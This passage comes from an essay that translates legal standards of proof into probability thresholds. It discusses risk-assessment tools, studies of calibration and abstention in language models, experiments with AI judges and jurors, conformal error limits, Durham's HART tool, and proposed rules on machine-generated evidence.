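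Jellema doubts that surveys can settle how bad each kind of error is. In one study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought that one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed, while the median doctor thought that one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under Kaplan's rule, the patients' threshold is above 99% and the doctors' is 12.5%. In another study, judges set the probability needed for a short psychiatric commitment at values from 1% to 56%.

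Jellema would instead choose values openly, calculate the threshold and revise the values if the result is unreasonable. Jellema's example is an imaginary law that sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment facility for up to two years. Leaving a harmless person alone has a value of 0, and leaving a dangerous one alone has a value of −1. Jellema first sets the value of detaining a harmless person at −0.1 and of detaining a dangerous one at −0.05. The losses in Kaplan's formula are then 0.1 for a needless detention and 0.95 for a missed offender, which gives a threshold of about 10%. Jellema finds that far too low, changes the two detention values to −0.7 and −0.35, and gets 52%.

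Jellema has an independent reason for changing the ratio. The original ten-to-one ratio came from an argument comparing three days of commitment with a killing, which is a poor guide to two years of detention for a possible assault. But the 52% is based as much on the intuition that 10% is too low as on the arithmetic, so the method can look like adjusting the inputs until the answer feels right. Its main advantage is that critics can see which value to dispute.

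The table shows how informative a flag would have to be to reach each of these figures at a base rate of 3%.

| Basis for the threshold | Required probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jellema's first values | About 10% | About 3.5 |
| Mayson's example in dollars | About 34% | About 17 |
| Jellema's revised values | About 52% | About 35 |
| Clear and convincing evidence that violence will occur | About 75% | About 97 |

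Only the first threshold is within reach of current tools, and Jellema rejects it.

Slobogin argues that a legal standard must specify the harm, the period, and the alternatives to confinement, as well as a probability. Under his example of a complete rule, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a person will more likely than not commit a violent act within five years unless imprisoned. Many tools fit such rules badly. Some count minor assaults as violence, and many forecast over two years or more, although federal law normally requires a trial within about 100 days of arrest. If the risk were constant, a 30% chance over two years would be about a 5% chance over 100 days. Tools based mainly on fixed facts such as criminal history also provide little information about whether supervision or treatment would work as well as confinement.

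### What "likely" means in sexual-predator cases

Sexual-predator commitment laws express the required risk in words. They let a state confine someone it considers likely to commit further sexual violence, often after a prison sentence ends. The federal version requires clear and convincing evidence. Courts in several states have applied "likely" without saying what probability they mean. In 1997, Eric Janus and Paul Meehl tentatively translated it as 50%. Vars found that state laws and court opinions set different thresholds, and that the Supreme Court had left the minimum undecided in three major cases.

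Jellema quotes one instruction under which the court decides what is "likely" case by case, considering how serious and how certain the threatened harm is and whether an intervention could prevent it. This is close to a verbal version of Kaplan's rule, since a more serious harm lowers the probability required. It lets the threshold fit the case, but two men with the same risk can receive different decisions because their judges weigh the harms differently.

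Low base rates can be much less of an obstacle in commitment cases than before trial. According to Slobogin, between 5% and 20% of people in groups such as sex offenders, psychiatric patients facing commitment and prisoners go on to offend violently. At a base rate of 20%, if a tool's high-risk label has a likelihood ratio of 4, half of the people given that label will go on to offend violently. Some existing tools reach that ratio.

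The missing time limit can matter as much as the missing percentage. In the higher-risk comparison group for Static-99R, a score of 5 corresponds to a five-year reoffending rate of about 21%. If that risk stayed constant, the fifteen-year rate would be about 51% (1 − 0.79³), although risk usually falls with age, so the true figure would be lower. A court that reads "likely" as more than 50% but sets no period could release or commit a man with this score.

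## Does a language model's confidence track the standards?

Risk tools score a short list of facts about a person, and most of these tools forecast arrests. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can process a whole case file. A user can ask it the question a court has to answer, such as how likely it is that the defendant took the money. The answer helps apply a standard of proof only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

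### Three ways to get a probability

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a question has a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", the probability of the chosen token can serve as the model's confidence. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

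A stated percentage is the easiest measure of a model's confidence to get, but in small models it is nearly useless. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven open models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, although most of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never gave a rating below 50. Nearly every answer, right or wrong, would pass a threshold of 0.91. Recalibration could lower those ratings to about 70, but they would still not show which answers to trust. Cacioli notes that larger models or more elaborate prompts may do better.

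Ratings that vary more may still not measure the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had GPT-4o and three other models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer again and had to either commit to it or reply "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence also followed commitment more than correctness in four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

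A standard of proof applies to the probability that a claim is true. If a model's stated confidence of 90% partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, it may already include something like a threshold, and comparing it with a standard of 0.91 would apply a second threshold.

Token probabilities track correctness better, but many commercial models don't reveal them, and training or written reasoning can make them less reliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about nine percentage points in four small open models. A simple correction brought the calibration error back to roughly its earlier level. The problem is harder to fix in models that reason in writing. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had an open model,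 gpt-oss-120b, explain its reasoning before giving a verdict on a factual claim. Across 279 verdicts, the probability of the verdict token was never below 0.9999, because the token only repeated a verdict the model had already reached in its explanation.

Repeating a question shows how stable an answer is. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small model checked 300 claims against fixed evidence. Reordering the evidence changed whether the verdict was right for 8% of the claims. But stable answers can still be wrong. Xu combined three different models into a panel, and in 27 cases the majority took a side although the evidence conflicted. In 14 of those cases, all three models agreed. If models share a bias, counting their votes makes the mistake look more certain.

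### A standard of proof written into the scoring

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models state guesses with confidence partly because developers grade them on tests with no penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know", so such a test in effect sets the standard of proof at zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

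They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has a positive expected score when

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces the left side to p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p exceeds t. This is Kaplan's rule, with the penalty as the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error. A developer can therefore build any standard of proof into the scoring once someone has expressed it as a probability.

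| Standard | Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause, federal judges' average | 0.45 | 0.8 points |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 0.50 | 1 point |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 0.75 | 3 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt, from Blackstone's ratio | 0.91 | 10 points |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt, stricter figure | 0.95 | 19 points |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would lower the target to about 0.67.

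*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. With a target of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper points out that the rule gives a model an incentive to answer at the right times but does not ensure that the model's estimate of p is accurate.

Courts also differ from exams because they cannot decline to answer. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that judges must decide even unclear cases, and that the burden of proof settles those with too little evidence. To adapt the scoring to a criminal trial, a developer would replace "I don't know" with "not proved". The model would earn 1 point for convicting a guilty person, lose 10 for convicting an innocent one, and get 0 for any acquittal. It would then need 91% confidence in guilt to convict, but acquittal would have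 no threshold. If the model could also earn a point for declaring someone innocent, it would need 91% confidence for that too, and it would return no verdict in the many cases where its confidence in guilt was between 9% and 91%.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Moon tested whether twelve versions of four small open models would follow a stated threshold. The prompt gave the scoring rule and a threshold, and the models answered short factual questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstention, lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A developer who looked only at the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models had become properly cautious.

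The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon gave them one. A model told that an answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it under a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it under 0.9. On a scale where following the threshold perfectly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about three points.

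An ordinary program can apply the threshold instead of the model. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and is then asked in a separate prompt whether the answer is correct. The program takes the token probability of "correct", recalibrates it using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeds the threshold. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when they could abstain.

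| Threshold | Model decides: share answered | Model decides: answers right | Program decides: share answered | Program decides: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

As the threshold rises, the program releases fewer answers and a larger share of them are right, though at 0.9 it still falls just short of the target. It also depends on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set, it scored worse at the 0.75 threshold than a model that never answered.

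Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but not accurately. According to Moon, four frontier models in a later test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored better by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain below thresholds from 0 to 100% on questions with four options. Moon reports that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. If wording affects a model's behaviour that much, a legal phrase such as "clear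 and convincing" may not set the same threshold in two models.

### Forecasting a human rights court

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, measured the calibration of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both frontier models in mid-2026, on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states. The models received the facts of each case and estimated the probability that the Court had found at least one violation. Saka chose the cases so that the Court had found a violation in exactly half.

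Opus 4.8's probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of 16 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by 21. With only 200 cases, a perfectly calibrated model could show a gap of about seven points by chance, so the true errors are probably smaller. An error of 16 points would still be as large as the difference between clear and convincing evidence at 0.75 and proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 0.91. The models' AUCs were 0.83 and 0.85, about the same as the 0.84 of a simple program that used only word frequencies.

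A model calibrated on the balanced sample would be badly calibrated on the full test set of 1,000 cases, and vice versa, because the Court found a violation in 89.8% of the full set. By Bayes' theorem, a case with a 50% chance of a violation in the balanced sample has a 90% chance in the full set.

Saka also tested a popular method for improving such forecasts, in which the model scores each paragraph of the facts and the scores are combined with Bayes' theorem. This raised the calibration error to about 46 points for both models. In one case, the domestic courts had rejected a father's claim to establish paternity as too late. Opus gave the whole case a 70% chance of a violation, and the Court did find one. It scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, all favouring a violation. But the formula started from the 89.8% base rate and treated any score below that as evidence against a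 violation. Five scores were below it, and the combined probability fell to 12%.

Starting from 50% would have produced the opposite error. The same nine scores would multiply to odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation, because the formula treats overlapping paragraphs as independent evidence. The prosecution made the same mistake in *People v. Collins*.

Selective prediction works better. The system decides a case only when its confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a person. Saka set the cutoff with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to limit errors. At a 90% setting, Opus decided about half of the 200 cases. Saka's figures imply that about 14% of those decisions were wrong, compared with about 23% if Opus had decided every case. An error rate of 14% would still be too high for a standard of 0.91.

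Saka's best result came from the word-frequency program, not a language model. The program was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, but it decided only 14% of the 1,000 cases. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 89.8% of them. The program also could not reliably keep its error rate within the target when it predicted that the state would win.

### What courts decide and what happened

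Saka's labels record what the Court found. A model calibrated to such labels gives the probability of a particular finding, which can be very different from the probability that the defendant did what the other side claims.

Suppose a criminal court convicts whenever the evidence makes guilt at least 91% likely. It convicts all of 100 defendants whose guilt is 95% likely, and five of them are innocent. A model perfectly calibrated to verdicts gives each of these defendants a score of 1. The court acquits another 100 defendants whose guilt is 85% likely, and the model gives each of them 0, although 85 are guilty. The scores therefore depend on the court's standard of proof as well as the evidence. If victims then sued the second group for damages, the evidence would easily meet the preponderance standard, but a judge who relied on the model's 0 would dismiss every claim.

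Real judges also disagree. If half of them would convict on evidence that makes guilt 90% likely, a model calibrated to verdicts gives such a case a score of 0.5. That score reflects the judges as much as the evidence, so any bias in their verdicts will affect it too.

The problem is smaller at the human rights court, where the outcome depends partly on legal questions that the court has the authority to settle. But even there, forecasting may look easier than it is, because a model tested on the facts in a judgment gets a clearer case than the judges had. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, points out that judges write those facts after reaching their decision and filter them in ways that hide the uncertainty at trial.

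### Models as judges and jurors

Other researchers ask language models to decide cases rather than forecast decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided for a previous study. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent favoured upholding his conviction. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the approach with GPT-5 and a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. Measured against the answers the researchers considered legally correct, GPT-5 made no errors, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same dispute made significantly more.

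These results are impressive on questions of law, but a standard of proof applies to disputed facts, and the war crimes appeal used agreed facts. The judges' sympathy also shows why court decisions are doubtful labels, since a model calibrated to them would assign a lower probability of liability to a likeable defendant.

A model that ignores sympathy may still respond too much to good advocacy. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had models of differing ability argue each side and other models decide. A good judge listens to argument but doesn't simply side with the better advocate, so Suttle and Lillis measured how far the decision depended on who was arguing. They found that a model's apparent persuadability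 changes when it hears one advocate instead of two, so tests with a single persuader are a poor guide to how it would respond in court. The appeals can't be used to check calibration, because the original judges disagreed and there is no agreed right answer. But if a better advocate raised a model's probability of guilt from 0.88 to 0.93 on the same evidence, the verdict would change under any threshold between those figures.

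Wu simulated jurors on a much larger scale. GPT-5.4 wrote juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and 500 controversial criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Twenty models played the jurors and produced 432,000 decisions. Adding a statement by the defendant left the verdict unchanged about 70% to 80% of the time for most models. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average, partly because some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission. Conservative profiles produced harsher verdicts than liberal ones, and jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds matched their own.

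The patterns resemble findings about human jurors, which is useful for lawyers rehearsing a trial. But the verdict changed with the juror's profile while the evidence stayed the same, which is a reason for caution about using these verdicts to judge whether evidence meets a standard of proof. Wu's cases are invented, so nobody can say which verdicts were right. Wu varied the jurors, the defendants and their statements, but not the standard of proof.

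### Taking a side without proof

A standard of proof also determines what a court does when the evidence falls short. Xu tested how four models handle similar cases in fact-checking. Each model received a claim and a set of evidence and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The table shows how often the models chose "supports" or "refutes" when the correct label was one of the other two.

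| Model | Took a side on conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Took a side on insufficient evidence (35 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% |

The prompt described conflicting evidence in detail, told the models not to reduce it to one side and gave three worked examples. With a plain list of the four labels, the models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Failure to detect the conflict explains only part of this. When Xu showed GPT-5.6 Terra the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it pointed both ways, the model identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45.

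Raising the confidence threshold would not help much. In Xu's earlier panel of three models, the average stated confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it took the correct side on clear evidence. A threshold of 0.9 would have let through 16 of the 28 wrong verdicts.

Conflicting evidence is less like a trial than it seems, because almost every contested trial has evidence on both sides, and a court may still find one side's case much stronger. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels. The column for insufficient evidence is closer to law, because a party with the burden of proof must lose if it has no adequate evidence. All four models have lower rates in that column, though Mistral Small 4's is only barely lower, and the sample is small.

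Some models make the opposite mistake and give too few definite verdicts. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, about 70% of the 300 claims had a definite answer, but one model returned a definite verdict on only 79 of them. A court could not correct for both tendencies with one warning about overconfident AI.

### Testing the instructed standard

No published study seems to have directly tested whether changing the instructed standard of proof changes a language model's verdict at the right point. Moon comes closest, but uses trivia questions and numerical thresholds.

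The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could base it on *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera*, in which the company had to prove that its workers were exempt from overtime pay. They could write many versions of such a dispute, with evidence that makes the exemption anywhere from 40% to 99% likely, and set those probabilities by stating how often each kind of evidence appears when the claim is true and when it is false. Bare statistics would be a poor choice, because a model might not treat them as proof, just as McKinlay's law students did not.

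The model would then judge each version under three instructions: preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the exemption is 60% likely to apply, the company should win under the first and lose under the other two. As the evidence gets stronger, the verdict should switch just above 50% under the first standard, at about 75% under the second and at about 91% under the third. If the model switches at the same point under all three, the instructions aren't changing the threshold it applies. If it switches in the right order but at the wrong points, a developer may be able to correct it.

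The researchers should also ask for the probability in a separate conversation. It should match the evidence and stay the same whichever standard the instruction specifies. If it rises when the standard falls, that would suggest the model is adjusting its assessment of the evidence to fit the verdict. The researchers can also move the burden to the workers, so they must prove they are not exempt. At 60%, neither side can meet the clear and convincing standard, so whichever side bears the burden should lose.

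Half of the prompts could use only the legal words and half could add the percentage. Kagehiro and Stanton's students responded to numbers but not to words, and Moon's models barely responded even to numbers. The last stage would replace the stated frequencies with witness accounts of staged thefts, where the researchers know who took the property. This stage is necessary because Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to a threshold when given the probability, but hardly at all when they had to judge their own answers.

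## How could a standard be built into a decision-support system?

A developer who wants to build a standard of proof into software must make several choices, only some of which are technical. A hypothetical tool that advises police on whether to search cars for illegal guns can illustrate them, because a search usually shows whether the tool's score was right.

### One design, step by step

The police force first writes down the claim being scored, which here is "there is an illegal gun in this car now". Whether the driver has a record is a different claim. The force also specifies which cars the tool will score, because calibration holds only for that population. In this example, the tool scores only cars that an officer has already proposed to search, with reasons, so it acts as a check on the officer.

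An accountable body, such as a legislature or an elected police board, then decides how bad one kind of error is relative to the other and publishes its reasons. Suppose the board decides that a needless search is as bad as a missed gun. Kaplan's rule then gives a probability threshold of 0.5. The board can't set the threshold below what the courts accept as probable cause, so its choice can only add protection against needless searches.

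Next the developer calibrates the tool on the force's own records, fitting the scores to older searches and checking them on last year's. Berk and colleagues warn that calibration can be very hard to achieve for criminal justice tools. One reason here is that nobody knows what was in the cars officers did not search, so the force limits the tool to proposed searches.

Suppose officers searched 4,000 cars last year and found guns in 1,200. The scores are estimates, and another equally accurate model might put a car scored at 0.52 on the other side of the threshold. The developer therefore adds a band around the threshold in which the system gives no advice.

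| Score | Advice | Cars | Guns found | Share with guns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | Supports a search | 800 | 600 | 75% | 7 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | None | 600 | 300 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Below 0.4 | Advises against a search | 2,600 | 300 | 12% | 0.3 |

In the middle band, the officer has to justify the search without the tool. If the tool gives no answer, that must not count as approval, because the police bear the burden of showing that a search was lawful.

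A judge who reviews a search should see both the hit rate of 75% and the likelihood ratio of 7, because the hit rate partly reflects the officers' skill in choosing cars, as with the drug dog Lex. If the officers became careless and only 10% of the cars they proposed contained guns, a flag with the same likelihood ratio would be right 44% of the time, below the board's threshold.

The force therefore has to re-test the tool on a schedule, and again whenever the law or the pattern of searches changes. Small tests provide little information about the tool's accuracy, because the intervals around their results are wide. Officers who follow the tool's advice also stop searching cars that score below 0.4, so the force no longer learns what those searches would have found. Searches in the middle band still supply outcomes near the threshold, where accuracy matters most.

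Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, present ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police that partly addresses this question. Its questions include whether a force can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives, and whether it can validate the tool's accuracy "reasonably periodically", but the checklist does not mention calibration.

### Putting a ceiling on an error rate

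The board might also want a guaranteed limit on mistakes, for example that the tool will support a search of at most 5% of the gun-free cars that officers propose to search. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, shows how to provide such a guarantee by using past cases to choose a threshold that keeps an average loss below a chosen limit. The method works with any model, including a badly calibrated one.

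In this example the loss is 1 if the tool flags a gun-free car and 0 if it does not. Let n be the number of gun-free cars in the records, k the number of those that score at or above a candidate threshold, and α the limit. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Last year's records contain 2,800 gun-free cars, so k, the number of those cars flagged, can be at most 139. A threshold of 0.6 flagged 200, so the developer has to raise it until it flags no more than 139.

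If the next gun-free car is like the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 2,801 scores. The tool flags the car only if its score lands in the top 140 places, so the chance of a flag is just under 5%. The added 1 in the formula stands for the new car. This addition makes little difference with 2,800 records, but with fewer than 19 records no threshold can meet a 5% limit, and the system must flag nobody.

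For a loss of 0 or 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction, the method Saka used to decide which human rights cases a model should leave to a person. Conformal risk control extends it to losses of different sizes, such as how many minutes police hold an innocent driver. The loss must never rise as the threshold rises, so the method cannot directly limit the share of flags that are wrong. A higher threshold can remove more correct flags than false ones. *Learn Then Test* (2021), by several of the same researchers, handles such cases by testing a set of thresholds and keeping those that pass, with a stated level of confidence.

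A 5% cap on the share of gun-free cars flagged also doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. If police used the tool on ordinary traffic, where 1% of cars contained guns, most of its flags would be wrong if it flagged the full 5% of gun-free cars.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that someone who shuffled the old and new cases together could not tell which were which. This assumption will fail if gun carriers learn what the tool looks for or if officers start proposing different cars.

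Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over drivers and over the samples of records that the developer might have drawn. If four-fifths of gun-free cars come from a district where the tool wrongly flags 2%, and the rest from a district where it wrongly flags 17%, the average is 5%. That limit gives little protection to drivers from the second district. With enough records, the developer could set a separate limit for each district, though every driver also belongs to other groups, whose error rates could still be higher. A court deciding whether police had grounds to search one car can treat the limit as evidence that the procedure is sound, but it still needs a finding about that car.

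### Durham's cost ratio

Police in Durham, England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which had a cost ratio built into it. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, an article by the campaign group Fair Trials, reports how widely police used the tool between 2016 and 2021.

HART consists of 509 decision trees, which vote on what an arrested person will do in the next two years. A "high" risk forecast predicts a serious offence such as robbery or wounding, "moderate" predicts only lesser offences, and "low" predicts none. Custody officers used the forecasts to help decide whom to offer a place on Checkpoint, a four-month programme open only to people with a moderate forecast. Participants who kept to its conditions avoided prosecution and a criminal record.

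In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), Sheena Urwin, then head of criminal justice at the force, tested the tool on 14,882 custody records from 2013. Urwin writes that "the organisation" decides the cost ratios, so the police chose the balance of errors, on the view that calling a dangerous person harmless is worse than the reverse. The table gives the results, with likelihood ratios calculated from Urwin's figures.

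| | Data used to build HART, 2008–2012 | Test data, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of serious offences | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| High-risk forecasts that were right | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Serious offenders forecast as high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a high-risk forecast | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Wrong high-risk forecasts per serious offender missed | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The last row is the closest thing to a cost ratio in Urwin's results, but it is a ratio of errors, which DeKay showed to be a different quantity. Urwin treats the two as the same. Counting only the most extreme errors, Urwin finds that the number of harmless people forecast as high risk for each serious offender forecast as low risk rose from 2.2 to 3.1, and concludes that the model became more cautious. But the model had not changed, and the ratio fell if all the high-risk errors are counted, as they are in the table. Neither ratio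 measures how much worse the force considered one mistake than the other.

The likelihood ratio fell by half in data from the next year, which is a strong argument for regular re-testing. Some loss was predictable because the first column is the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Urwin also points to a rise in recorded violence and sexual offences, and suggests refreshing the model.

Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, object to HART's treatment of false negatives as more serious than false positives. They argue that an arrested person is entitled to be presumed innocent, and hence harmless, so a criminal justice tool must treat a false positive as far more serious than a false negative. In their view, HART's weighting violated the rights of the people it scored, even if most of the public would have chosen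 the same weighting.

The argument is strongest for tools that lead to detention. The presumption of innocence concerns a past offence, and courts that allow preventive detention have not fully extended it to future conduct. People whom HART forecast as high risk were not locked up as a result, but they lost the chance to avoid a criminal record.

Yeung and Harkens's second objection is harder to answer. HART's designers worked hardest to avoid forecasting a dangerous person as low risk, but Checkpoint excluded both low-risk and high-risk people, so that mistake did not affect eligibility. The errors that did were wrongly placing people in the moderate-risk group and wrongly leaving them out of it. In the 2013 data, about 1,490 records were for people whom HART would have excluded as high risk but who went on to commit only lesser offences. A police force that had first written down the decision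 it faced would have weighed those errors.

The two scholars also say that developers should call such a tool an arrest predictor, because it learned from arrests. Urwin's case studies of three people support this. All three were among the 108 people whom HART forecast as low risk but who were later counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. For the acquitted person, 198 of HART's trees had voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so a system with an abstention band would have given no forecast.

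Yeung and Harkens add, in the first part of their article, that software fixes the balance between liberty and public safety in advance, while magistrates normally strike it case by case. Any design with a set ratio has this drawback. But officials who decide case by case also apply ratios, and nobody can inspect those.

### What officials do with the scores

Custody officers' forecasts often differed from HART's. In late 2016 Durham had officers make their own forecasts for 888 arrests without seeing the tool's. When HART forecast high risk, the officers agreed 10% of the time, and they put 64% of people in the moderate group. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, in Police Professional, gave later results, with an overall accuracy of 53.8% for HART and 52.2% for the officers. The gap was larger for low-risk forecasts, where 79% of HART's were right, compared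 with 67% of the officers'.

Two American studies examined judges who could see the scores. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, using an older tool than the Public Safety Assessment. The law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could depart from it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants.

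Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after a change in the law, so other changes in the state could have affected the results. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues avoided that problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports on 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did after release. It may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

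Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) and found that the Public Safety Assessment did not make judges' use of cash bail more accurate. Automatically following its recommendations would have led to worse decisions than the judges made. The trial is weaker evidence about calibrated scores in general, because the assessment gives no probabilities and draws mostly on facts that judges could find in the file.

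Calibrating a score does not calibrate the decisions that people make with it. In the earlier example, half of the 600 cars in the middle band contain guns. If officers searched 300 of these 600 cars, choosing them with good information of their own, they might find 210 guns, a hit rate of 70%. If they chose at random, they would find about 150. If they relied on a misleading sign, such as nervousness in drivers who merely fear the police, they might find 90, a hit rate of 30%. The scores are equally well calibrated in all three cases, but in the last case the searches fall well short of the board's threshold.

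Officials can also count a fact twice, for example by adding a driver's earlier gun conviction to a score that already reflects it. Judges can make the same mistake with a drug dog's hit rate. An agency therefore has to show officials which facts the score already includes, and record the final decisions and their results along with the scores.

### What current rules require

The main American proposal on machine-generated evidence is Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The version published for comment, printed in Law360, would cover machine output offered without an expert witness if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The court could admit such output only if it met the reliability requirements for experts in Rule 702(a) to (d). Under those requirements, the evidence must help the court, rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, and come from a reliable application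 of those methods to the case. The rule would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

The proposal has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment closed in February 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) recommended no action for now. The committee revised the draft and planned further study, including a small conference in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three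 years from taking effect.

The published text does not require calibration or set a numerical threshold for a score. A judge applying Rule 702 may ask about a method's known error rate, and a party could use poor calibration to argue that a method is unreliable. The only standard of proof it involves is the preponderance, which applies to whether the evidence meets the requirements for admission. Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover most tools that police and courts use before trial, because the federal rules of evidence largely do not apply to warrants, bail or sentencing.

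The European Union went further in its 2024 AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Such use is illegal even if the predictions are right 95% of the time. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. According to the Act's preamble, nobody should be judged on predicted behaviour without a reasonable suspicion based on such facts, which puts EU lawmakers on the side of those who think a high probability is not enough.

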